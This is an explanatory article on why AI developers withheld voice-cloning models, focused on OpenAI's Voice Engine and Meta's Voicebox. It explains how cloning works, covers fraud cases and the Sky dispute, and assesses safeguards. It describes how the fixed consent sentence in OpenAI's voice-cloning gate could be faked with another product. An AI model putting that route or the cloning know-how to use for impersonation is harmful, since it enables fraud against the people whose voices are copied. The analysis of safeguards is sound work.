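# Withheld voice-cloning and media-generation models, and what they reveal about AI developers' risk judgments

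## What it means to withhold a media model, and what observers read into it

In the first half of the 2020s, several AI developers announced models that could copy a person's voice or generate realistic images and video, but withheld the model, its code, or only the capability that worried them. Withholding in this sense differs from secrecy because the developer discloses that the model exists. Developers usually withheld these models over concerns about impersonation, fraud and disinformation. Some of the models were later released to the public on stricter terms, and other companies meanwhile sold products with similar capabilities.

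Some of these developers also build general-purpose AI systems, which many researchers believe carry catastrophic risk, the risk that advanced AI causes death or disruption on a very large scale, through misuse or because people lose control of it. Outsiders can rarely observe what a company's leaders privately think about that risk, but they can observe a refusal to release a finished model. When a developer says that a voice model is too easily misused to release, outsiders may learn a good deal about how it views far larger dangers if the refusal comes from a general caution about AI. They may learn nothing about those views if the company simply wanted to avoid being associated with a bank fraud.

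Companies' wording sometimes supports the broader reading. OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024), which introduced the Voice Engine model, attributes the decision not to release it widely to the company's "approach to AI safety", a phrase that covers much more than telephone scams.

### How a few seconds of speech become a cloned voice

Voice cloning means generating speech in a particular person's voice from a recording of that person. Sun, Yang and Lyu (2026), in *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection*, distinguish it from ordinary text-to-speech, which reads text aloud in any voice, and from voice conversion, which alters an existing recording so that someone else seems to be speaking. In cloning, the operator supplies a sample of the target's voice and a text that the target may never have spoken.

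The voice sample first goes into a speaker encoder, a neural network trained to tell speakers apart. The encoder produces an embedding, a short list of numbers that captures what makes the voice recognisable. An acoustic model then uses the text and the embedding to predict how that speaker would say the sentence, usually as a spectrogram (a chart of which frequencies carry energy at each moment) or a string of discrete audio codes. Finally, a vocoder or decoder turns this prediction into a sound wave. Some newer systems work more like language models. VALL-E, from 2023, represents speech as a sequence of codes and generates new ones based on the sample, much as a text model continues a paragraph.

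Zero-shot voice cloning needs only a few seconds of audio from a speaker absent from the training data, and no further training on that speaker. The oldest methods stitched together recorded fragments and needed a new database for every voice. Neural systems of the late 2010s needed less speech, but an engineer still had to retrain the model for each speaker and store a separate copy. The survey *Voice Cloning* (2025) reports that few-shot methods, which are intermediate, use between a few seconds and five minutes of reference audio. Sun and colleagues report that zero-shot systems can carry background sound from a noisy sample into the output, and that quality drops for accents that are rare in the training data.

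The shorter the sample a voice-cloning model needs, the more people fraudsters can target. Hours of clean speech exist for actors, broadcasters and politicians, but a few seconds are available for almost anyone who has recorded a voicemail greeting or appeared in a video online. If the model also needs no retraining for each voice, a criminal can move from one target to the next with almost no extra effort.

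Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, tested how convincing cloned voices are. They cloned 220 speakers with a commercial product from ElevenLabs, using only two recordings of each person. About 300 listeners then heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, the median listener answered "same" 83% of the time. The figure was 11% for two different people with similar voices, so listeners were not just answering "same" to everything. A second group heard single clips and judged whether each was real or generated. They recognised 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices, where guessing would give 50%. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) cites a meta-analysis with a similar average for audio, 62%, though that estimate rests on only eight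 results and has a wide margin of error.

These experiments are an imperfect guide to how well people would detect a cloned voice in a scam call. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) points out that most detection studies use isolated clips, without the script and pressure of a real fraud. On the phone, a suspicious person can ask a question that only the person being imitated could answer. But the listeners in Barrington and colleagues' study knew that any clip might be artificial, and a frightened parent gets no such warning.

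### From full secrecy to open weights

Release is a matter of degree. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts generative systems announced between 2018 and 2022 into six levels of access.

| Level | What outsiders get | Example, as first released |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or an announcement with selected samples | Google's image generator Imagen |
| Gradual or staged | The system in instalments, with time for research in between | OpenAI's language model GPT-2, in four sizes over nine months |
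| Hosted | Use through the developer's own site or app | The image generator Midjourney |
| Cloud or API | Use from the customer's own software, which the developer can monitor and limit | OpenAI's language model GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The trained model, without some other components | Meta's language model OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Every component, including the training data | BigScience's language model BLOOM |

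Outside research and auditing get easier further down the table, but control gets harder. The biggest change comes when users can download the model. Once a developer publishes open weights (the model's trained parameters), users can remove its safety filters and the developer cannot recall it. Even a plan to move gradually toward open weights may fail. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, and the weights leaked 12 days later.

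Solaiman separates the choice of who gets access from the choice of infrastructure. A hosted model can be open to everyone or gated, meaning that only approved customers and researchers can use it. For voice models, a typical condition of gated access is proof that the speaker consents. Gating works best when the developer still runs the model and can revoke an account, because an approved user can pass a downloaded model to anyone.

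The gradient places whole systems, but a developer can also release some of a system's capabilities and withhold others. Voice Engine is the clearest example. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024), the company had used the model since 2023 to power preset synthetic voices, based on hired actors, in ChatGPT and in a service for software developers. Only a small group of partners could create custom voices with it. OpenAI therefore withheld only general access to voice cloning, and gave up less than the phrase "withheld Voice Engine" suggests.

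Observers also cannot infer a developer's motive from the level of access. Solaiman lists competition and intellectual property alongside misuse as reasons for withholding training code and technical details, and finds that large companies moved toward closed release after 2019 while groups founded on openness did not. The more powerful language models from large companies tended to be closed. This may be because those models are more dangerous, but they are also worth more to their owners.

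### Narrow misuse and catastrophic risk

Developers who withhold voice models mostly cite narrow misuse, in which a person uses a tool to commit a specific wrong. Such misuse differs from catastrophic risk in who suffers, how soon, and whether anyone can trace the harm to a product or undo it.

The victims of narrow misuse are usually identifiable. Sun and colleagues cite a British energy company that lost $243,000 in 2019 to a caller who used a cloned voice of its parent company's chief executive. *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)* (2026), a classification of the risks of synthetic voices, adds artists and public figures whose voices others use without permission. A catastrophe would harm people who had never heard of the product, and probably the developer's own staff.

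Voice fraud is also already happening, and statistics partly capture it. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which compiles complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, records 22,364 AI-related complaints in 2025 and losses of $893 million, about 4% of all reported losses. The share involving voice cloning is unknown; KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) also mentions fake profiles, identity documents and videos. Nobody has a comparable record for catastrophe, so a developer who fears one is relying on forecasts and arguments, and competent people can disagree widely about its probability given the same evidence.

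Whether people can trace harm to a product bears most directly on a developer's motive for withholding it. In January 2024, tens of thousands of Democratic voters in the United States received a call that imitated President Biden's voice and told them not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. Barrington and colleagues name the political consultant behind it, the magician he paid $150 for the audio, the telecommunications company that carried the calls, and the product used, ElevenLabs, which sold voice cloning for as little as $5 a month. The consultant was fined $6 million and the carrier $1 million. Barrington and colleagues mention no penalty for ElevenLabs, but the company is now publicly linked to the call. This is reputational exposure, the damage a developer expects to its name, customers or political standing if people trace harm to its product. Solaiman warns, however, that a deployed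 system's effects may be hard to trace back to it. Still, a company can fear this kind of publicity whatever it believes about the future of AI. It has less reason to worry about publicity when considering a disaster so large that one firm's reputation would no longer matter.

Some narrow harms are partly reversible. The FBI has a process for stopping and recovering fraudulent payments, which works best when the victim reports the fraud quickly. A voter who stayed home cannot vote the next week instead, and some frauds ruin people for good, but society as a whole recovers. The worst catastrophes would leave nobody able to repair the damage. Whether a release can be undone is a separate question from whether its harms can be. Open weights cannot be recalled once published, even if each resulting fraud is small, so a developer can have good reason to take special care over publishing them without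 expecting a catastrophe.

A voice model is at the narrow end on all four points, and fear of fraud is enough to explain a refusal to release it, though the developer could also fear catastrophe. Outsiders should treat the refusal as evidence of that deeper fear only to the extent that a developer who fears catastrophe is more likely to refuse than one who fears only fraud and embarrassment.

### Why other developers have a stake in the answer

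Like outside observers, a developer with a similar model may want to know why its competitors withheld theirs. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) give a reason in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. When any one of several actors can take a step alone, the most optimistic of them decides for all, so the step is taken too often. They call this the unilateralist's curse. One of their examples is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. Many people could have introduced them, and in 1859 one grazier, Thomas Austin, did so, expecting little harm.

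The effect needs no bad motives. Suppose that *N* actors each want to proceed only if the step benefits the common good, and that each estimates its value with an independent random error. If the step is in fact harmful, and each actor has a probability *p* of mistakenly judging it beneficial, the probability that at least one goes ahead is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

If a step has a true value of −1 and actors estimate that value with errors drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a single actor will wrongly judge the step worthwhile about 16% of the time. The probability that at least one actor proceeds is about 50% with four actors and over 80% with ten, even though no individual is more reckless. The problem is worse for irreversible steps, such as publishing open weights.

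Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which each actor should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the bias. The actors could do this in three ways. First, they could pool their information. Second, they could discount their own estimates of the action's value, on the reasoning that an estimate that decides the outcome is probably the most optimistic one. In one version of the model, a lone actor should proceed whenever the estimate is above zero, while each of four actors should wait for an estimate of at least 1. Third, they could defer to the group in what they do while keeping their own opinions. Under one such rule, which requires no communication, an actor proceeds only if it judges that a majority of those able to take the step would vote for it.

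A developer who follows this rule has to guess how its competitors would vote, because companies seldom publish their internal deliberations. A public refusal to release is weak evidence of that vote. The model behind the rule assumes that everyone is judging the common good, but a competitor may have held back for legal reasons, or because it planned to sell its system later. The model also assumes independent errors. If three companies withheld because a fourth had done so, the four refusals provide little more information than one. Bostrom and colleagues also observe that a vote among those capable of acting leaves out anyone who judged the project a bad idea and stopped developing the capability. A company that never built a voice cloner for that reason has nothing to withhold, so an outsider who counts only withheld models will miss the most cautious companies.

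Deference can also prevent beneficial actions. *The Unilateralist's Curse* concedes that history does not clearly favour its principle of deference, since much of what people now regard as progress began with individuals who defied their contemporaries. It gives the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers although most colleagues with access would presumably have voted against it. The paper suggests that successful defiance may simply be easier to remember, and that older societies had other, stronger pressures against acting alone. A forum essay, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, uses the concession to argue the other side. Neither settles the matter for voice models, and a developer who releases one after others have declined is not necessarily the careless optimist the paper describes.

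### Four questions for each case

What a developer withholds gives some indication of why. A company that offers preset voices but refuses custom ones is worried about impersonation, or wants to appear so. One that refuses all access, even to researchers, may be worried about something broader or protecting a trade secret.

When a company withholds a model, the harm it cites is evidence only of what it was willing to say in public. The stated reason can also fit the facts badly. OpenAI presented its limited preview of Voice Engine partly as a way to learn, but a commentator at GZERO Media doubted that anyone needed such a test to understand the risks, because criminals were already calling parents in their children's voices.

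Withholding a model reveals more about a developer's view of risk when the developer gives up more by doing so. Public relations alone is a hard way to explain giving up a large market or a lead over competitors. But a company with no view about catastrophe might well hold back a research prototype that has no customers and obvious legal risks, because it loses little by doing so.

What a developer does after withholding a model can help show why it withheld it. If it released the model once it could verify the speaker's consent, its concern was probably narrow, and it had found a remedy. If it released the same capability without new safeguards after a competitor did, either the original reason was weaker than it sounded or the company had concluded that its own restraint no longer protected anyone. A model that is never released is the hardest case to interpret, since companies also abandon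 products they have lost interest in.

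## OpenAI's Voice Engine, 2022 to 2026

OpenAI built Voice Engine in late 2022. ChatGPT users had been listening to the model's preset voices for six months when OpenAI announced in March 2024 that it would withhold general access to the model's voice cloning.

### One model behind preset and custom voices

In June 2024, OpenAI explained how Voice Engine works. The model learned from recordings paired with transcripts to predict the most probable sounds a speaker would make for a given text, across many voices, accents and speaking styles. To generate speech, it needs a text and a 15-second sample of the speaker. It uses diffusion, a method also common in image generators, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until the result closely matches how that speaker would say the text. Voice Engine does zero-shot cloning, which means that nobody retrains or adjusts the model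 for a particular speaker, though it needs a longer sample than some systems do.

OpenAI makes its preset voices with the same process. Professional actors recorded a 15-second sample for each of six voices for its text-to-speech API, so each is a clone of an actor who agreed to it. A custom voice differs only in who supplies the sample. OpenAI could therefore have sold voice cloning without developing the model further, although it would have needed consent checks and monitoring.

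OpenAI added the preset voices to ChatGPT in September 2023 and to its API in November. OpenAI says it confined the September launch to ChatGPT's voice feature because the technology carried new risks. It had begun demonstrating the model to senior policymakers that summer, and a small group of companies began testing custom voices late that year.

### The launch that OpenAI dropped

OpenAI had come close to releasing Voice Engine more widely. It planned to add the model to its API on 7 March 2024 under the name Custom Voices, according to BGR's *ChatGPT delayed a feature that people shouldn’t be allowed to use anyway* (2025), which relays a TechCrunch report. OpenAI would have given access to 100 developers whose apps had a "social benefit" or used the technology in "innovative and responsible" ways. It had set prices, which BGR gives as $15 per million tokens for standard voices and $30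 for high-quality ones, but it did not launch the product on that date. On 19 March it applied for a trademark on the name Voice Engine, according to Fortune's *OpenAI holds back public release of tech that can clone someone’s voice* (2024), an Associated Press story. Ten days later it announced a preview that developers could not sign up for.

Why OpenAI changed its plan in those three weeks is unclear. *OpenAI Holds Off on Voice Cloning Tech for Now*, published in Speech Technology, attributes the delay to fears of misuse, which matches the company's own account. But the abandoned launch would also have restricted access, so OpenAI was tightening limits it had already planned. The prices and the trademark application also make it hard to believe that its managers saw this model as a step toward catastrophe. The company seems more likely to have expected to sell the product and then become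 nervous about the timing.

In its announcement of 29 March, OpenAI gave the risk of misuse as its reason for withholding the model and described the risks as "especially top of mind in an election year". New Hampshire voters had received the fake Biden call two months earlier. The company also cited its "voluntary commitments", presumably the safety promises it had made to the White House. A clone of a candidate's voice traced to OpenAI would have embarrassed the company in front of the officials deciding how to regulate AI, so its political standing was at stake as well as the safety of possible fraud victims.

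OpenAI said it would decide "whether and how" to deploy the technology after more tests and public discussion, and it urged others to prepare either way. It wanted banks to stop accepting a voice as proof of identity, governments to explore protections for people's voices, and the public to learn that convincing fakes exist. It also asked for faster work on ways to trace where audio comes from. This advice implies that cloned voices would circulate whatever OpenAI did, and several start-ups were already selling them. The company can hardly have expected its restraint to keep cloning away from fraudsters, but it could keep its own model out of the next scandal and perhaps give banks some warning. It also advertised the product by publishing sample clips with the warning.

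### Partners, rules and two conditions

Most of the partners OpenAI presented had sympathetic uses for the model. Age of Learning, an education company, produced voice-overs with it and combined it with GPT-4 to answer pupils aloud. Dimagi, which makes tools for community health workers, used both models to coach them in Swahili and in Sheng, an informal mixed language spoken in Kenya. Livox, a communication app for people with disabilities, gave users who cannot speak a less robotic voice. HeyGen, which makes avatars for marketing and sales videos, had the most commercial use. It translated people's speech into other languages while keeping their own voices.

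Doctors at the Norman Prince Neurosciences Institute used the model to restore the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech to a vascular brain tumour. They took the voice sample from a video she had recorded for a school project.

Partners had to agree not to impersonate a person or organisation without consent or a legal right, to get the original speaker's explicit and informed consent, and to tell listeners that the voice was artificial. OpenAI also barred them from building tools that let individual users create their own voices. That rule kept the number of cloned speakers small and left each clone in the hands of a company that OpenAI knew. OpenAI watermarked the audio so that it could trace a clip back to the model, and monitored how partners used it.

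OpenAI set out two further conditions for any broad deployment, by itself or others. The service should verify that the original speaker is knowingly adding their voice. It should also keep a "no-go voice list" to detect and block new voices too similar to those of prominent figures.

These conditions protect different people. Verification helps anyone whose voice a stranger might copy, including the parents and children whom phone fraudsters imitate. A list of prominent voices guards only against imitations of people such as politicians and celebrities, whose cloned voices can mislead many people at once and attract the most press coverage. Neither condition addresses any AI danger other than impersonation, and a company could meet both with fairly ordinary software and staff. If OpenAI meant them seriously, it thought it could solve the problem with Voice Engine.

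### The dispute over Sky

Seven weeks after the announcement, one of OpenAI's preset voices drew a public complaint from Scarlett Johansson. On 13 May 2024, OpenAI had unveiled GPT-4o, a model that could hold a spoken conversation, and demonstrated it with a voice called Sky. Sam Altman, the chief executive, posted the word "her" that day. Many people took this as a reference to the 2013 film *Her*, in which Johansson voices an AI assistant. Johansson said that Altman had asked her the previous September to voice ChatGPT, that she had declined, and that Sky sounded "eerily similar" to her. *Scarlett Johansson says she's 'shocked, angered and in disbelief'* (Grantham-Philips, 2024) reported her claim that even close friends could not tell the difference. She also said that OpenAI "reluctantly" agreed to remove the voice after her lawyers wrote to ask how the company had made it.

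OpenAI denied that Sky imitated Johansson. The timeline in OpenAI's *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen* (2024) starts with a casting call on 10 May 2023, which drew more than 400 submissions in under a week. The casting team narrowed these to 14 actors, and OpenAI chose five, who recorded their voices in June and July. Altman first spoke to Johansson on 11 September, to discuss her becoming a sixth voice. She declined a week later, and OpenAI launched the five voices, including Sky, on 25 September. Altman approached her team again on 10 May 2024, three days before the GPT-4o demonstration. OpenAI paused Sky on 19 May.

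A Washington Post article, reprinted in the Spokesman-Review as *OpenAI didn’t copy Scarlett Johansson’s voice for ChatGPT, records show*, largely supports this account. It cites documents, recordings, casting directors and the actor's agent as evidence that OpenAI hired the Sky actor months before Altman contacted Johansson. The agent said nobody at OpenAI ever mentioned Johansson or the film to the actor. The Post's reporters listened to brief recordings of her first voice test and found her natural voice identical to Sky. Some of the documents came from OpenAI, which had an interest in the outcome, but the agent and the casting directors gave the same account.

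OpenAI might have lost in court even if its account was true. Mitch Glazier, who heads the Recording Industry Association of America, told the Post that Johansson might have a strong case. He compared it with one that the singer Bette Midler won against Ford in the 1980s, after she refused to sing in its advertisements and the company hired an impersonator. Mark Humphrey, an intellectual property lawyer, thought a jury would have to decide whether listeners could identify Sky as Johansson. He thought Altman's post and two approaches to Johansson counted against OpenAI. If the company had never wanted a voice like hers, it would have to explain why it contacted her again just before the launch.

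The dispute shows how easily a developer's reputation can be damaged. OpenAI withdrew Sky six days after a major product launch, even though nobody had cloned Johansson's voice, lost money or misled a voter, and the actor behind Sky had fully consented. The episode gave the company another reason not to let thousands of customers create voices under its brand, although the decision to withhold Voice Engine came earlier.

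The Sky dispute also tested the two conditions from March. Sky would have passed a consent check, because the speaker had consented. A strict list of prominent voices might have blocked it, since OpenAI had proposed to stop voices "too similar" to famous ones, however they were made. Such a list would be unfair to a working actor who happens to sound like a star. The Sky actor said the backlash felt personal because this was her natural voice and people who knew her well had never made the comparison.

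### Unintended imitation in GPT-4o

GPT-4o's design created another problem. Voice Engine reads supplied text aloud, whereas GPT-4o takes in and produces speech with a single neural network, generating the words and the voice together. OpenAI places a sample of the chosen preset voice in the system message, the hidden instructions that precede a conversation, and trains the model to answer in that voice. The model therefore has a built-in ability to follow a voice sample.

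OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (August 2024), a safety report, describes rare cases during testing in which GPT-4o unintentionally answered in the user's own voice. In a clip OpenAI published, the model bursts out with "No!" and then continues the sentence in a voice similar to the tester's. It was probably continuing the audio it had just received, much as VALL-E is designed to do.

OpenAI added two defences. In the later stages of training, it trained GPT-4o to imitate example answers spoken in the preset voices. It also built a separate classifier that checks the voice while GPT-4o is speaking and cuts off the output if the voice does not match the selected preset.

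In OpenAI's internal tests, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation. The test samples included other preset voices, clips of the model copying a voice from the prompt, and various human recordings. Precision was 0.96 in English and 0.95 in other languages, so about one alarm in 20 to 25 was false and could end a harmless conversation. The perfect catch rate deserves some caution because OpenAI chose the samples and decided which deviations were meaningful. The company still described unintentional voice generation as a weakness of the model and relied on the classifier to keep the remaining risk minimal.

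OpenAI could withhold Voice Engine by refusing to accept customers' recordings, but millions of people might be giving GPT-4o a sample of their voices every time they spoke, so the company had to suppress a capability that was already running in its product. OpenAI called the dangers of deliberate cloning with GPT-4o "very similar" to those it had identified with Voice Engine, and named fraud and false information. It restricted GPT-4o to preset voices to address impersonation, and concluded that voice did not meaningfully increase the severe risks it tracks under its Preparedness Framework.

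OpenAI still used Voice Engine internally to test GPT-4o. Its researchers used it to turn written test questions into speech, partly with voice samples from 27 English speakers from a wide range of countries, and compared GPT-4o's answers across accents.

### From preview to paid product

Custom voices were still in preview in May 2025, more than a year after the announcement, when BGR reported that only a short list of partners had access. The election that OpenAI had mentioned was six months past, so it cannot explain the whole delay. Lack of technology is not a convincing explanation either, because OpenAI had a program that compared voices in real time by August 2024, and a basic consent check needs a similar comparison between two recordings. Legal caution after Sky, other priorities and continuing concerns about misuse could all have contributed. In a statement quoted by BGR, OpenAI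 said it was learning from partners who used the model in speech therapy, language learning, customer support, video games and avatars.

On 22 December 2025 OpenAI announced "broader access" to Custom Voices, the name it had reportedly chosen for the abandoned launch of March 2024. *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) presented the product as a way for organisations to reach customers in a "unique brand voice". New speech models made the copies more faithful to the original sample and more accurate across dialects. OpenAI was releasing the capability it had once withheld, using newer models than it had in 2022. It still limited access to eligible customers, which it described as a safety measure.

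ChatGPT's own users did not get this option. In July 2026 OpenAI introduced GPT-Live, a voice model that can listen and speak at the same time, with nine preset voices in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes it as built "for conversation, not voice impersonation", with safeguards against copying a real person. Testers had tried to make it clone and impersonate voices with the external safeguards switched off, and OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) reports that its behaviour complied with company policy even then. That would be an improvement on GPT-4o, but OpenAI gives no figures to support the claim. At the end of July OpenAI began adding SynthID, an inaudible watermark developed by Google DeepMind, to supported GPT-Live audio. OpenAI's public verification tool can detect the watermark.

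Developers gained access to GPT-Live-1 on 10 September 2026, at five cents a minute, and could apply for custom voices through OpenAI's sales team. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) advertises the model for telephone calls, among other uses. An approved customer can give a cloned voice to a system that answers questions and copes with interruptions on the phone. This would be more useful to a fraudster than a model that only reads out prepared text. OpenAI expanded the service less than two months before the American midterm elections. Either it trusted its new approval process more than it had trusted its partner rules in 2024, or it had become less worried about election years.

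By October 2026 every API customer could create a new voice without a recording by using prompt-to-voice, a feature that generates a voice from a description of its accent, apparent age, pitch and pace. Each organisation can keep up to 100 of these voices. OpenAI tells customers not to request an imitation of a named person, a public figure or a fictional character, and does not allow children's voices. But a description can produce a familiar voice without naming anyone. The casting directors who found Sky also worked from a list of qualities, such as warmth and charisma.

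OpenAI has left its customers with part of that legal risk. It normally promises to cover API customers against claims that the output infringes someone's intellectual property. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), dated 13 November, exclude prompt-to-voice from this promise. If a company's invented assistant turned out to sound like a well-known actor, the company would have to face any resulting claim without OpenAI's cover. The terms also forbid customers to reproduce anyone's voice without express consent.

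### The gate in late 2026, compared with the conditions of 2024

OpenAI still restricts cloning from a recording to approved organisations, which must apply through its sales team. Its public guide gives no eligibility criteria. Once approved, the customer uploads a consent recording in which the speaker reads a fixed sentence, available in 16 languages. The English version begins "I am the owner of this voice" and gives OpenAI permission to build a synthetic copy. The upload fails if the speaker departs from the script. The customer then uploads a sample of up to 60 seconds, which the system rejects if the speaker does not match the consent recording. Each organisation can clone at most 20 voices. An earlier version of the rules, in OpenAI's *Text to speech* guide, had the same consent step and cap but limited samples to 30 seconds.

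| | Preview, March 2024 | Custom Voices, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can clone a voice | A small group of chosen partners | Customers approved through the sales team |
| Sample | 15 seconds | Up to 60 seconds |
| Speaker's consent | Partners must obtain it; OpenAI calls for verification before any broad deployment | A scripted recording that must match the sample |
| Voices for individual users | Partners may not offer tools for this | At most 20 recorded voices per organisation |
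| Prominent voices | OpenAI calls for a no-go list before any broad deployment | No list in the public guide |
| Disclosure and tracing | Listeners must be told; watermark and monitoring | Listeners must be told; SynthID watermark on supported GPT-Live audio |

OpenAI has largely met its condition on consent. A fraudster who finds a stranger's voice in an online video will almost never find that person reading OpenAI's sentence, so old recordings are useless without the speaker's help. But the sentence is public and never changes, so someone could clone the victim's voice with another company's product, generate the sentence, and submit it as consent. A random phrase for each applicant would make this harder to prepare, though it would not stop someone who could generate speech on demand. OpenAI's guide mentions no test for artificial consent recordings, so the main protection against this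 trick is OpenAI's approval of customers. The cap of 20 voices also helps because it rules out a mass-market cloning app, whatever a customer's contract allows.

There is much less evidence for the list of barred voices. The guide for Custom Voices does not mention one. The ban on requesting public figures through prompt-to-voice is an instruction to customers, and the safeguards in ChatGPT apply to a product in which users cannot create voices. OpenAI may keep a list without publicising it, perhaps so that nobody can probe for gaps, but it could disclose that the list exists without naming the voices on it. ElevenLabs' *What are No-Go Voices?* describes a measure that restricts clones resembling prominent public figures, and the company says it is considering adding more voices.

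The consent check provides some of the same protection as a list. To clone a senator's voice, a customer would need the senator's consent recording or a convincing fake. A list would add protection against the fake, and against an impersonator who consents to having an imitation cloned. The Sky case suggests it would also hinder honest customers. OpenAI can argue that it attached the condition to "broad deployment" and that a service with a sales gate and a cap of 20 voices isn't broadly deployed. It could no longer argue this if it opened recorded voices to all API customers, as it has done with described ones.

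## Meta's Voicebox and Audiobox

On 16 June 2023, nine months before OpenAI announced its limited preview of Voice Engine, Meta presented Voicebox, a model that could imitate a speaker from a two-second sample. Meta released neither the model nor its code to the public. But it did publish a detailed account of how Voicebox worked, and other researchers later drew on that account to build a model that anyone can download.

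### Cloning as a way of filling gaps

Le, Vyas and colleagues (2023) trained Voicebox on a single task, which was to reconstruct a hidden part of a recording from the remaining audio and a transcript of the whole. They trained one version on 60,000 hours of English audiobooks and another on 50,000 hours in six languages.

Voicebox fills the gap by flow matching, a method of turning random noise into realistic data, in this case a spectrogram. During training, a program blends a real spectrogram *x* with random noise *x*₀. The proportions depend on a number *t*, which runs from 0 (all noise) to 1 (all speech). Leaving out a tiny constant, the blend is

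x_t = (1 − t)x₀ + t·x.

As *t* rises, the blend moves in a straight line from noise to speech at a constant velocity, *x* − *x*₀. The network receives the blend, the value of *t*, the visible audio and the speech sound due at each moment, and learns to predict that velocity. Training reduces the prediction's squared error over the hidden audio. To generate speech, the program starts from fresh noise, moves a small step in the predicted direction, and repeats until *t* reaches 1. Diffusion models follow a more complicated path, which usually takes more steps. In Le and colleagues' tests, flow matching gave good results with eight runs of the network, while a standard diffusion method needed more than 64.

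Voicebox needs only this gap-filling ability to clone a voice. The operator joins a sample of the target's voice to a blank stretch and supplies the words for both. Voicebox treats the result as one recording with a large gap. Because a voice rarely changes in the middle of a recording, the model has learned to fill the gap in the same voice as the sample. Its training also prepared it for very short samples. Le and colleagues hid at least 70% of each clip, and no clip was longer than 16 seconds, so the model never received more than about five seconds of speech. It has no separate speaker encoder, and it copies the sample's mood and background noise along with the voice.

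Voicebox can remove a barking dog from a recording or replace a misspoken word with the same operation, and only the position of the gap it fills changes. This made a partial release difficult. OpenAI could offer Voice Engine's preset voices without accepting customers' recordings because it ran the model itself. But anyone who downloaded Voicebox to clean up a podcast could also have used it to clone a stranger's voice or change a few words in a politician's genuine speech.

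### The lead over VALL-E

Meta's *Introducing Voicebox* (2023) compared the model with VALL-E, the Microsoft system that held the previous record. Voicebox's word error rate, the share of words a speech recogniser gets wrong when transcribing the generated audio, was 1.9%, against 5.9% for VALL-E. For similarity to the original voice, where 1 is a perfect match, Voicebox scored 0.681 and VALL-E 0.580. Meta also described Voicebox as up to 20 times faster.

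Voicebox did outperform VALL-E, but two of these three comparisons need qualifying. The similarity scores compare each copy with a version of the sample that has passed through the model's own vocoder. Le and colleagues say that such scores are not comparable between models with different vocoders, and they prefer to compare with the original recording. They have those figures for both models in only one test, in which the model is given the first three seconds of a sentence and continues it. Voicebox scored 0.593 and VALL-E 0.452.

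Voicebox's speed advantage over VALL-E depends on how many times it runs its network. With two runs, it took about 0.3 seconds to produce ten seconds of audio, 20 times faster than VALL-E. With 64 runs it was 4% slower, and the headline accuracy figures come from a setting with 32. Since Microsoft had not released VALL-E, Le and colleagues timed their own reconstruction of it and could not include it in their listening tests. Listeners in those tests rated Voicebox's clones 3.71 out of 5 for similarity to the speaker, while real recordings of the same person scored 4.01.

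Voicebox also matched VALL-E's similarity with roughly two seconds of sample audio instead of three. Meta therefore had good reason to think that its model was the strongest voice cloner yet described in print, and its worry about misuse was at least plausible.

### What Meta published instead

Meta gave a one-sentence explanation for withholding Voicebox, citing "the potential risks of misuse", and said it was not releasing the model or code "at this time". The Independent noted that Meta did not name specific harms. A second announcement on Meta's corporate news site, also called *Introducing Voicebox* (2023), lists possible uses for the technology but does not mention misuse or the decision to withhold the model.

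The company did publish audio samples, the research paper and a description of what it called a "highly effective" classifier for detecting Voicebox's output. In Le and colleagues' tests, the classifier separated untouched recordings from Voicebox audio without error. However, a classifier could just as easily recognise real speech that had merely passed through the vocoder, so it was probably detecting traces of the vocoder. When Le and colleagues put the real recordings through the vocoder as well, accuracy fell to 91% for clips in which Voicebox had generated 90% of the speech sounds, and to 70% for clips in which it had generated 30%. Guessing would give 50%. A forger who altered a short passage and used another vocoder might well have escaped detection.

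### An open model built on the same method

The paper gave competent engineers most of what they needed to rebuild the model: the training task, the network's size and structure, the learning rate, and the proportion of each clip to hide during training. Meta said the training recordings were public-domain audiobooks. Outsiders did not have the finished model.

In October 2024, 16 months after Meta announced Voicebox, a team mostly from Shanghai Jiao Tong University released an open model of the same kind. In *F5-TTS*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2024) credit Le and colleagues and an earlier team for the task of filling in missing speech. They started from E2 TTS, a system from earlier in 2024 that they describe as based on Voicebox. They hid the same proportion of each clip as Le and colleagues had, and adopted some of Voicebox's methods for encoding where each sound belongs. But they changed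 the network's structure and removed the need to match every speech sound to an exact stretch of audio.

| | Voicebox, June 2023 | F5-TTS, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 330 million parameters | 336 million parameters |
| Training data | 60,000 hours of English audiobooks | About 95,000 hours of English and Chinese from a public dataset |
| Word error rate | 1.9% | 2.4% |
| Similarity to the original recording | 0.66 | 0.66 |
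| Released | Paper and audio samples | Paper, code and trained weights |

The two teams used different selections from the same collection of recordings, so the scores are only roughly comparable. Training F5-TTS took a little over a week on eight high-end graphics processors, which many university laboratories can afford. Chen and colleagues warn that people could use the model to fool voice-identification systems. They call it "imperative" to add watermarks and develop a detector, but because the model's weights are open, they could not make anyone follow this advice.

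Withholding Voicebox therefore delayed an open model of its type and quality by 16 months at most. During that time, people without the skill to train such a model, including most fraudsters, had no finished version to use, although they could use other products. A longer delay would have required Meta to withhold the paper too. Even that might not have gained much time, because a team that included Voicebox's first author had published flow matching in 2022, and other researchers had published an earlier form of speech infilling.

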